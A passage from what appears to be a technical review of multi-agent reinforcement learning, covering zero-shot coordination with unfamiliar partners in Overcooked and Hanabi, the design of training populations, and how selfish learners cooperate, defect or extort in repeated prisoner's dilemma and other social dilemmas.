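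Agents trained on varied tasks outscored agents trained in the standard kitchens when both were tested there in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero every time in 100 new kitchens. The result was similar in a simpler game, in which two players must move to different goal squares. The agents trained on varied tasks scored 0.931 in that game with new partners in a layout they had never seen, while a perfect response would score 0.955.

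Jha and colleagues then tested the agents with 80 people in two of the standard kitchens. Agents trained on varied tasks scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and lower than E3T, but unlike those two methods, they had not trained in those kitchens. Participants still rated them above E3T for adapting to a person's actions, and found them less frustrating. These agents also collided with people less often.

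These results favor varied tasks over varied partners, but the agents that scored zero in new kitchens had each trained in a single kitchen, so their scores are weak evidence about partner variety. A fairer test would vary both. When Jha and colleagues first tried this, agents trained with E3T's noisy partners in varied kitchens scored only 28 in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained in varied kitchens without the noisy partners. The noisy partners slowed learning, and the agents may have needed longer training or larger networks.

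Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, successfully combined varied partners with varied environments. They trained partners in self-play across many kitchens and saved early, middle and late checkpoints. They then trained a new agent with these frozen partners, also across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

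One test was a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if they meet at one of two goals. Agents trained only on varied layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Varying the layout may not remove a convention such as "meet at the upper goal", which works equally well wherever the goals are.

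The combined method also had the highest cross-play scores in the standard kitchens, although it had not trained in any of them, and it did better than training on varied tasks alone in 100 new kitchens. In two standard kitchens, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five alternatives, including Fictitious Co-Play and training on varied tasks alone. Varying the task therefore teaches skills that transfer to new settings, but varied partners still help where several conventions work equally well.

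### Choosing the pool

A larger pool of partners can cover more conventions. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one-round games in which one player picks a row of a 50-by-50 table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where they cross. With a population of two, every method did well in self-play and much worse in cross-play. Enlarging the population markedly improved the cross-play scores of their own method, in which partners share most of one network to save memory.

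But greater variety does not always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) produced the most behaviorally diverse population of those they compared in Overcooked, but agents trained with it coordinated worse with strangers. Across several measures of diversity, they found that a population's diversity poorly predicted how well it prepared an agent. Two partners may walk different routes while doing the same job, or differ in ways that no realistic partner would.

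In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tried to make training partners differ in more meaningful ways. A language model described distinct styles of play, such as a cook who specializes in putting onions in pots, and then wrote a program for each style. The researchers trained agents with these programs and tested them with partners that people had scripted separately. They reported each agent's score with its worst partner, which an average over the pool can hide.

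In a game with four equally good meeting points, Fictitious Co-Play scored 0 with its worst partner, while agents trained with the written partners scored 1.41. In Overcooked, the scores were 0 and 31.2. The advantage is uncertain in both games. In the meeting game, CoMeDi, which trains partners to work badly with one another so that they adopt incompatible conventions, scored 1.40. In Overcooked, the average of 31.2 had a standard deviation of 44.6 over five training runs.

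### Inferring the partner's type

Even with a good pool of partners, one agent may struggle to learn a separate response to each kind and may settle for a compromise that works tolerably with most of them. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this in a 16-round signaling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, earning 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and earn 0. He then learns the true number.

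There are 24 ways to match four signals to four numbers, and each self-play pair may choose a different one. If all 24 are equally likely, a guess in the first round loses half a point on average. Bob should decline to guess until he can work out what a signal means. He would then earn about 13 points on average, compared with 16 for a pair that already shares a code. A fixed strategy that ignores earlier rounds can average no more than 0. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, a single best response did about as well as their alternative when the pool was small but fell behind as the pool grew.

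Their alternative trains several specialists. It first groups partners by how well they work together. For two self-play pairs A and B, the similarity is:

similarity = (total score of the two mixed pairs) / (total score of the two original pairs)

If the original pairs earn 100 each and the mixed pairs earn 60 and 40, the similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm uses these values to form groups, and each group gets its own best response. Other networks learn to predict a partner's next goal, such as picking up an onion. One general network learns from all partners, and each of the others learns from one group. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's, and plays that group's best response.

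Ni and colleagues trained agents with 10 partners and tested them with 10 held-out ones in seven kitchens. The specialists matched or beat the single best response in six of the seven kitchens when agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when agents could see only part of it. In Counter Circuit, enlarging the pool from 5 to 75 partners helped both methods but helped the specialists more. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) proposes a related method that estimates the position and actions of a partner that is out of sight.

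### Coordination without a training population

The strongest recent results in the harder kitchens come from a method with no training pool. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. They told the models that each program's partner would come from an independent run, but gave them no access to the programs from other runs. The table averages the results over the six kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed.

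| Method | With its own partner or copy | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with added starting situations | 164 | 12 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Other-Play randomly swaps equivalent options during training, such as A and B in the matching game, so that agents learn to ignore arbitrary labels. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored low even when paired with copies of themselves, which suggests that they barely learned these tasks and that unfamiliar partners were not their only difficulty.

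The language models may have coordinated partly because their training gave them similar ideas about sensible play. Memory of the benchmark is a less likely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs also worked well together in two newly designed ones. Programs by different models were compatible too. The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the best self-play score, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Some of the models' notes show that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program against, in effect making its own small population.

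Results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, show that high cross-play scores can mislead. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must interpret a limited number of hints. Agents trained by a self-play method with extra randomness scored 24.5 with their own training partners and 24.4 in cross-play with agents from other runs of the same method. They scored only 4.4 with a program that follows conventions used by human players, so they had become compatible with one another but not with outside partners. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the same partner, and 20.3 when the model had received a written description of the conventions.

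### What a shared reward guarantees

An agent that earns a high reward with strangers in a common-payoff game is a good partner in that game, because both players receive the same reward. If the agent has policy π, and its partner changes from policy σ to σ′, both players' returns change by exactly the same amount:

change in each player's return = J(π, σ′) − J(π, σ)

When rewards are shared, a clumsy or spiteful partner can lower both players' returns, but no partner can profit by exploiting the agent. A partner that seeks reward has no reason to look for the agent's weaknesses, except to work around them. If researchers froze the agent and trained a new partner to maximize its own reward, they would get the agent's best teammate.

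The same reasoning applies to a pool of partners. The agent and its partners have the same average return, so the best response to the pool is the policy that benefits its members most on average. A pool that covers too few kinds of partner can still leave the agent unprepared for a new one, but the agent cannot gain at that partner's expense.

These guarantees concern the reward in the game, which may differ from what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice but a human player prefers to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trained only with onion cooks, spoils the tomato soup even though both players share the same score. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward does not reflect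 how people approach the task.

The table lists the properties that a shared reward guarantees and what becomes of each when rewards differ.

| With a shared reward | When rewards differ |
|---|---|
| Any gain for the agent is an equal gain for its partner | Fails: one player can gain while the other loses |
| No partner can profit at the agent's expense | Fails: exploitation can pay |
| A reward-seeking test partner has no reason to seek out weaknesses | Fails: a weakness may be worth finding |
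| The best response to a pool is also best for the pool's average return | No longer guaranteed |
| The agent's return shows how well its partners did | Fails: partners' returns need separate measurement |
| The best joint outcome is an equilibrium | Holds in Stag Hunt, fails in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma |

In a social dilemma, the best response to a pool of partners may be to defect. Conventions can still clash, and players may also disagree about which one to adopt because each prefers different terms.

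## When the best response to a varied population is to defect

A selfish learner cooperates only if cooperation earns more than defection, on average, with the partners in its training pool. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this depends mainly on how those partners respond to defection. An agent trained with a large and varied pool can still learn to defect if many of its partners do not punish defection.

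### Which partners make cooperation pay

Suppose the pool contains three kinds of partner. A share q play tit-for-tat, a share a always cooperate, and a share b always defect. (Here q is a share of the pool, not a probability of cooperating.) With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 over 100 rounds, an agent earns these totals:

| Agent's policy | With tit-for-tat (q) | With always-cooperate (a) | With always-defect (b) |
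|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 300 | 99 |
| Always defect | 104 | 500 | 100 |
| Advantage of tit-for-tat | 196 | −200 | −1 |

Averaged over the pool, tit-for-tat beats constant defection only if:

196q > 200a + b

Unconditional defectors barely affect the result, because tit-for-tat scores only one point less against them than constant defection does. In a pool without unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat is the better policy as soon as more than one partner in 197 plays it. Unconditional cooperators matter far more, because constant defection gains more against each of them than it loses against a tit-for-tat player. In a pool split equally between tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, no partner defects first, yet constant defection averages 302 points and tit-for-tat 300.

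Longer games make the condition easier to meet, but only up to a point. For n rounds, the condition is (2n − 4)q > 2na + b, which for 10 rounds gives 16q > 20a + b. As n grows, it approaches q > a, so tit-for-tat players must outnumber unconditional cooperators however long the game is.

Defection is also the best response to partners that cooperate at random. If a partner cooperates with a fixed probability x whatever the agent does, defecting earns the agent 1 + x points more per round than cooperating. Constant defection would still be the best response to a pool of a thousand such partners, each with a different x.

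### Probing for partners that do not retaliate

An agent with a memory can do better than either policy in the table by testing its partner and then adapting:

1. Defect in round 1. If the partner defected too, keep defecting.
2. Otherwise, cooperate in round 2 and see what the partner does.
3. If the partner defected in round 2, it was retaliating, so cooperate from then on. If it cooperated, defect from then on.

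| Partner | Agent's moves | Agent earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | D C D D D … | 498 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C C … | 299 | 299 |
| Always defect | D D D D D … | 100 | 100 |

Compared with playing tit-for-tat, probing loses one point with tit-for-tat players, gains 198 with unconditional cooperators and gains one with defectors. If q, a and b are the respective shares of these partners, probing beats tit-for-tat whenever 198a + b > q, so one unconditional cooperator for every 197 tit-for-tat players is enough. It beats constant defection whenever 195q > 2a, which takes only about one tit-for-tat player for every hundred unconditional cooperators. For most mixes of these three partners, the best response is therefore to cooperate only with partners that can punish defection. With tit-for-tat players and defectors, an agent that does this looks almost exactly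 like a conditional cooperator.

Grim trigger makes probing costly because it never forgives. Suppose the agent gives up if its partner is still defecting in round 3. With grim trigger it then earns 5 points in round 1, nothing in the next two rounds, and 1 in each of the other 97, for a total of 102. Tit-for-tat would have earned 300. If grim trigger makes up a share g of the pool, probing beats tit-for-tat only if:

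198a + b > q + 198g

Each grim trigger thus cancels out one unconditional cooperator. With equal shares of all four partners, probing and tit-for-tat both average 249.75 points, while constant defection averages 202. Any further grim triggers make tit-for-tat the better policy. Unconditional cooperators benefit as well, since an agent cannot tell them from grim triggers until it has defected. (These sums leave out the last few rounds, in which an agent that knows when the game ends can defect more safely.)

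*Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which tests language-model agents in Melting Pot games, notes the same risk in the prisoner's dilemma scenarios. If the partner turns out to be a grim reciprocator, a defection makes it defect for the rest of the episode.

In Robert Axelrod's first computer tournament, in 1979, a program called Downing lost points this way. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) lists the scores from the tournament's 200-round matches. Downing scored 597 against tit-for-tat, which is what two opening defections followed by steady cooperation would earn. Against Friedman, which played grim trigger, Downing scored 202 and tit-for-tat scored 600. Downing finished tenth of 15.

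Tit-for-tat's victory also depended on which programs had entered. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight programs that never defected first against each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place with three others.

### Strategies trained for tournaments

Training strategies to maximize their own score can make them mostly cooperative if enough of their co-players retaliate harshly. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to maximize their average score against more than 170 others, many of them from published research. They used evolutionary and particle-swarm algorithms, which keep and vary the most successful candidates. The trained strategies took the top 11 places in a tournament of 176. The best averaged 2.955 points per round, close to the 3 points each player gets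 when both cooperate.

The top three strategies never defected first and retaliated quickly. Training did not produce strategies that force a partner to accept a smaller share. Harper and colleagues suggest that this may be because the pool included harsh retaliators. They add that the best settings for a trained strategy depend on the pool of opponents.

Good behavior of this kind may end after one mistake. One of the trained strategies, which remembers only the previous round, always cooperates after mutual cooperation but never after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. It would therefore keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator unless it defected by accident, after which it would go on defecting because its partner would still cooperate. A test without accidental defections would not reveal this.

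In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments, each with between 3 and 195 randomly drawn strategies, and found no strategy that performed well in every setting. Strategies did best when their cooperation rate matched that of the tournament population. Winners of earlier tournaments no longer ranked near the top once the pool of strategies was large enough. In one sample tournament from the paper, three of the top five strategies never went back to cooperating after defecting if their partner did not defect in return.

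### Partners with varied motives

Researchers who train neural networks often vary their partners' motives and let the strategies follow. A common tool is social value orientation (SVO), an angle that sets how much weight an agent gives to others' rewards relative to its own. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replace an agent's reward r with:

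r̂ = r cos θ + r̄ sin θ

Here θ is the agent's SVO angle and r̄ is the average reward of the other players. An agent at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs its own and others' rewards equally, and one at 90° cares only about others. An agent with a negative angle gains when others lose.

The formula suggests why varied motives may fail to produce reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round with a cooperator, an agent gets 3 cos θ + 3 sin θ by cooperating and 5 cos θ by defecting, so cooperating is better above about 34°. With a defector, it gets 5 sin θ by cooperating and cos θ + sin θ by defecting, so cooperating is better above about 14°. Whatever the partner does, agents below 14° prefer to defect and agents above 34° prefer to cooperate. Those in between prefer to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. No angle makes an agent prefer to cooperate with cooperators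 and defect against defectors, so any reciprocity would have to come from what the agents learn about repeated play.

Madhushani and colleagues trained four bots together, at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. Each bot played half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the other bots. The games were Melting Pot versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they meet. In all three games, bots with higher angles collected a larger share of "cooperate" tokens. In a comparison group of four selfish bots, all four collected similar mixes of tokens.

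The researchers then froze the bots and trained a new agent with them. This agent received only its own reward, so it learned a selfish best response to the pool. They then tested it with Melting Pot's held-out partners. They put other agents through the same steps, with the four selfish bots as the pool, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

The payoffs below differ slightly from those given earlier for Stag Hunt and Chicken. The first four columns give the agent's payoff.

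| Game | Both cooperate | Only agent cooperates | Only agent defects | Both defect | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect | Defect |

In each game, the agent trained with the varied bots learned roughly the behavior shown in the last two columns. In Stag Hunt, it tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. The selfish bots had all learned to defect, and agents trained with them defected against everyone.

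In Chicken, the agent learned the opposite of conditional cooperation, tending to defect against cooperators and give way to defectors. If an agent always gave way, a partner that always defected would earn 5 points per round and the agent would earn 2. An adversary trained against such an agent would therefore learn to defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent defected with every test partner, including those that would have returned cooperation. Madhushani and colleagues explain that the bots had learned only unconditional strategies, to which defection is always the best response. In terms of the inequality, the pool had q = 0, even though the bots differed widely in how often they cooperated.

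### Scores with held-out partners

Madhushani and colleagues also tested a five-player game called Externality Mushrooms. Red mushrooms reward only the player that eats them, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Orange ones give the eater a small penalty and destroy red mushrooms. The incentives resemble those in Chicken, because a player does best by eating red mushrooms while the others eat green or blue ones. For this game, they added a fifth bot at 90°.

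The table gives scores on Melting Pot's scale from 0 to 1. "With checkpoints" means the pool also contained earlier versions of each bot, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The table lists the selfish bots' own scores first and the scores of Melting Pot's exploiters last.

| Game | Selfish bots | Selfish pool | Selfish pool, with checkpoints | Varied pool | Varied pool, with checkpoints | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
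| Stag Hunt | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.754 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.738 | 0.702 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.660 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.900 |

Excluding the exploiters, the varied pool produced the best agent only in Stag Hunt, where it led by 0.02. In Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, both agents trained with varied bots scored below both agents trained with selfish ones, and below the selfish bots themselves. In Externality Mushrooms, checkpoints helped a great deal, but more with the selfish pool. The published scores are averages over three seeds without error margins, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

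The result in Chicken is partly due to the test partners. Most of them defected often, and giving way was the more profitable reply to partners that cooperated about 40% of the time. The agents from the selfish pool gave way to these partners more often, but they did worse with constant cooperators because they exploited those partners less consistently.

The explanation for Stag Hunt is less convincing. Madhushani and colleagues write that the agent from the varied pool lost nothing by sometimes cooperating with defectors, because cooperating and defecting earn the same reward against a defector. But in their own payoff table, cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting earns 2.

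All the trained agents defected with every partner in the prisoner's dilemma, so they should have scored about the same. But the agents from the selfish pool scored 0.777 and 0.783, while those from the varied pool scored 0.738 and 0.702. The researchers leave this discrepancy for future work.

One possible cause is that the researchers classed an agent as defecting whenever it held more "defect" than "cooperate" tokens. An agent with 60% "defect" tokens and one with 90% would both count as defectors, but the first would earn 0.6 points per meeting with a constant defector and 4.2 with a constant cooperator, while the second would earn 0.9 and 4.8. The agents may also have differed in how quickly they collected tokens and met their partners.

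Whatever the cause, these agents scored between 0.70 and 0.78 by always defecting. As in Coins, a fairly high score therefore does not indicate cooperation.

### How many reciprocators the pool would have needed

The 100-round game gives a rough idea of what would have changed the outcome, if we treat the four bots as two unconditional cooperators and two unconditional defectors. The table shows the agent's average points when the designer adds other partners to this pool.

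| Partners added | Always defect | Probing | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300.0 | 299.0 | 199.5 |
| One tit-for-tat player | 260.8 | 299.0 | 219.6 |
| Three tit-for-tat players | 216.0 | 299.0 | 242.6 |
| Three grim triggers | 216.0 | 214.6 | 242.6 |

With a single tit-for-tat player in the population, probing would beat constant defection, so the agent would gain by responding to how its partners behave. It would still exploit the unconditional cooperators. Adding more tit-for-tat players would not stop this, but adding three grim-trigger players would. A designer who wants a selfish learner to cooperate conditionally therefore needs partners that punish even a brief test, as well as partners that reciprocate.

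Removing unconditional cooperators from the pool would also make tit-for-tat a better strategy, but training would then not determine how the agent treats them. An agent that had never met one might cooperate with it indefinitely or, like the tournament strategy described above, start exploiting it after one accidental defection.

### Learners with varied preferences of their own

In Madhushani and colleagues' experiment, the partners had varied motives but the agent under test was selfish. An earlier study, by McKee and colleagues in 2020, gave the varied preferences to the learners themselves. It used a different SVO reward, which treats the angle as a target:

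U = r − w |θ_SVO − θ(R)|, with θ(R) = arctan(r̄ / r)

The angle θ(R) describes how reward is divided between the agent and the others, and w sets the penalty for missing the target angle. If an agent earns 4 while the others average 1, θ(R) is 14°. An agent with a target of 45°, which corresponds to equal rewards, is then 31° off and is penalized. It would also be penalized if it earned less than the others.

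The two games were Cleanup, a river-cleaning game, and HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches. Apples in a patch regrow as long as at least one remains. Any player can gain an apple by taking the last one, but doing so permanently destroys the patch for everyone.

McKee and colleagues trained 12 populations per game in which all 30 agents had the same target, and 80 populations with targets drawn from a bell curve. The table shows some of the results. Equality again runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal shares.

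| Population | HarvestPatch: total return | Equality | Cleanup: total return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high total returns but divided them very unequally. Most agents did the work that kept the apples growing, while a few specialized in collecting them. Mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided most of this inequality, and in Cleanup they also had by far the highest total return.

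The study concludes that agents from mixed populations learned "particularly generalized" policies. It measured this by the median return, the return of the middle agent in each trained population. The median was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). A high median shows that success did not depend on a few specialists. It does not show how the agents would do with partners from outside their population, because they only played with others from their own.

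The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The mixed populations had averages of 15° to 75°, while the uniform ones were at 0°, 45° or 90°, so the two groups differed in prosociality as well as variety. At 45°, the only average found in both groups, mixing raised the total only slightly, and in Cleanup both totals were close to zero. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with a somewhat higher median in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but the study found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

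The spread of targets was also narrow, with standard deviations of 5.6° to 11.3°. A population with an average target of 75° would almost never contain an agent with a selfish target, so its members had little chance to learn how to deal with one.

Some of what the agents learned might make them exploitable. In one successful population from the first game, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. In one from the second, they cleaned more of the river and tended to start cleaning while there were still apples to pick. A selfish newcomer could take the apples they left and let them do the cleaning. To find out whether the agents would resist exploitation, researchers would need to put such a newcomer among four of them and compare its reward with what it would earn by cooperating.

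### Larger populations and unfamiliar groups

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested agents with others from outside their population. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in four games, plus populations of 16 in Capture the Flag, a contest between two teams. They measured each population's variety by estimating the probability that two randomly chosen members would act differently in the same situation. This probability rose with population size in every game.

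They then mixed agents from different populations. In HarvestPatch, one agent from one population joined five from another.

| Game | Incentives | Effect of a larger population in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Mixed-motive | None detected |
| Traffic Navigation | Coordination | None detected |
| Overcooked | Shared reward | Higher rewards |
| Capture the Flag | Competition between teams | Skill rating rose from 751 to 1145 |

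In the only social dilemma among the four, agents trained with copies of themselves did as well as those from populations of eight. With only five training runs per population size, the experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. But the result makes sense if the extra variety had little to do with cooperation. The agents in the larger populations all had the same selfish reward and differed mainly in their random starting points and experience. Two of them might approach the last apple by different routes, which counts as variety, and still both take it. The study notes that different actions can lead to the same outcome.

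The test is also weak evidence about resistance to exploitation, because the outside groups came from the same kind of selfish training. An agent's reward could stay the same either because it resisted greedy co-players or because it was just as greedy. The researchers also trained some populations with varied SVO targets and confirmed that their behavior was more varied, but the results for mixed groups compare populations by size, not by motive.

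A separate experiment in the same study is more relevant to the question. Every agent trained in self-play, but the number of training maps varied from one to 10,000. In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents that had trained on few maps and joined a group that had trained on many, and the lowest went to agents that had trained on many maps and joined a group that had trained on few. This held on both familiar and unfamiliar maps.

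The pattern resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector earns the most and a lone cooperator the least. Perhaps training on many maps taught agents restraint in harvesting, which narrowly trained agents then exploited. But the broadly trained agents may instead have been slower at harvesting, which left more apples for others. Rewards alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Training on many maps improved the agents' performance on new maps but did not protect them from this kind of loss.

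### What later work adds

No one appears to have directly replicated these three studies by late 2026. The SVO reward is still in use, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines it with a preference for fairness. The most relevant new evidence about pools of co-players is theoretical.

Wolfe and Plotkin examine what happens once agents have almost stopped cooperating after a defection, a stage that all their simulated populations pass through. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and brings its partner b. At this stage, an agent that always defects gains by returning cooperation slightly more often only if the following quantity, averaged over its partners, is positive:

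(bs − c)(s + 1)

Here s is the partner's degree of reciprocity. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, a tit-for-tat partner contributes 1 and an unconditional defector contributes −1/2. The agent therefore gains by starting to reciprocate only if more than a third of its partners play tit-for-tat.

That is a much higher threshold than the one in 197 from the earlier inequality. The payoffs differ, but the main reason is that the inequality compares complete policies, while a gradient learner compares its current policy with a slightly different one. Reciprocity is most beneficial when both players reciprocate strongly, so a small step towards it brings little of the eventual gain. A selfish learner can therefore keep defecting even when its pool contains enough reciprocators to make tit-for-tat the better policy.

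Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations support the view that the mix of partners at this stage is decisive. Populations with varied learning rates ended in generous tit-for-tat, and those with equal rates ended in constant defection. Switching a varied population to a single low rate at this stage did not change its outcome, and neither did switching an equal-rate population to varied rates. Learning rates mattered because they determined how many highly reciprocal agents were left by then.

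Too much forgiveness made exploitation profitable in these simulations, much as unconditional cooperators do in the inequality. The limit is forgiving a fraction 1 − c/b of defections, which is half with the values above. As the population's average forgiveness approached this limit, several of the most forgiving agents began to return cooperation less reliably. The rest of the population then became less forgiving, and all but one of those several agents went back to returning cooperation.

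The theory describes agents that follow a fixed rule within each game and adjust it between games. Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation from a mixed pool using agents that instead infer during a game how their partner is playing.

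## How inferring the partner's strategy can lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents in a pool where steady cooperation rarely benefited them, yet the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Playing with the fixed partners taught the agents to adapt to whichever partner they met, even though those partners did not reward them for cooperating. Because each agent adapted, another learning agent could push it towards cooperation.

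### A pool that mostly rewards defection

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector earns 2 and its partner loses 1. Each fixed partner's strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random between 0 and 1, so a partner could resemble tit-for-tat, a constant defector or a strategy that no designer would think of.

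In each round, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. Cooperating can make up for this only if it leads the partner to cooperate more later. Randomly drawn partners are, on average, as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation, because each of their five cooperation probabilities averages one half. Over a long game with such partners, a constant defector averages 1 point per round and a constant cooperator averages 0.

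Steady cooperation beats steady defection only if it raises the partner's cooperation rate by more than 50 percentage points, which is true for about 7% of the random partners. An agent that cannot tell its partners apart should therefore defect, as it should against unconditional partners. But if it can infer its partner's strategy during the game, it can do better by cooperating with the few strong reciprocators and defecting against most of the rest.

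The ability to infer a partner's strategy would not alone make an agent cooperate with another learner. Weis and colleagues attribute that cooperation to extortion, where an agent steers an adapting partner into cooperating on terms that give the extorter the larger share of the payoff.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can fix a relation between the two players' scores, whatever the partner does. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, an extorter with factor χ enforces:

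extorter's score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

The scores are averages per round over a long game, and mutual defection earns each player 1. With χ = 3, the extorter gains three points above 1 for every point the partner gains above 1. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the extorter cooperated, 7/26 after only the partner cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. The table shows the results with three partners.

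| Partner | Extorter cooperates | Extorter earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% of rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner does best by cooperating in every round, although the extorter defects in more than a third of them. Press and Dyson simulated partners that kept making small changes to raise their own scores against an extorter with a factor of 5. Every partner ended up giving the extorter its maximum of 3.94 while earning 1.59 itself.

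Extortion depends on the partner adapting while the extorter keeps its strategy fixed. Tit-for-tat does not adapt in this way. In a long game it earns the same as its partner, and the only equal scores that fit the relation the extorter enforces between their scores are 1 and 1, so the two end up defecting against each other. A partner that expects the extorter to change its strategy may also refuse to cooperate, accepting a low score for a while in the hope of earning more later.

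*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that some human players also did not cooperate more with an extortionate partner, even after a long time to learn. The experiment could not establish whether they failed to see that cooperating would earn them more or deliberately refused.

### From adaptation to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested each step of their explanation with a separate experiment. They first trained agents only with the random fixed partners, then matched them with specific fixed strategies. Within an episode, the agents inferred the partner's strategy and switched to the best response. Their network weights did not change during these games, so the adaptation came entirely from their memory of earlier rounds. The researchers call this an in-context best response.

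A new agent trained only against a frozen version of one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. The frozen agent looked for the most profitable reply, so the new agent could defect part of the time and still make cooperation the most profitable reply.

The size of the gain depended on the learning algorithm. With Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a method the researchers introduced, the extorter earned about 0.9 per round. This was more than its partner earned, but slightly less than the 1 that mutual cooperation would have brought. With A2C, a standard algorithm, the extorter earned about 1.25, which under these payoffs leaves at most 0.5 for the partner. The A2C agent played irregularly, and the researchers suspect that it had found a complex adversarial strategy.

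In the third experiment, two PPI extorters trained against each other. Within an episode, each drew the other into cooperating more. The updates between episodes then strengthened this tendency, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation.

This may seem surprising, because two extorters that never change would earn nothing beyond mutual defection. If each insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, analyze what happens when such players can change their demands. Each player in their model enforces:

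partner's score − k = s × (own score − k)

Here k is what the player would earn with a copy of itself, and s is how much the partner's score rises for each point the player's own score rises. The extorter with factor 3 has k = 1 and s = 1/3. Suppose a player keeps s at 1/3 but demands less by raising k to 2.

| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | k = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
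| k = 2 | k = 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| k = 2 | k = 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

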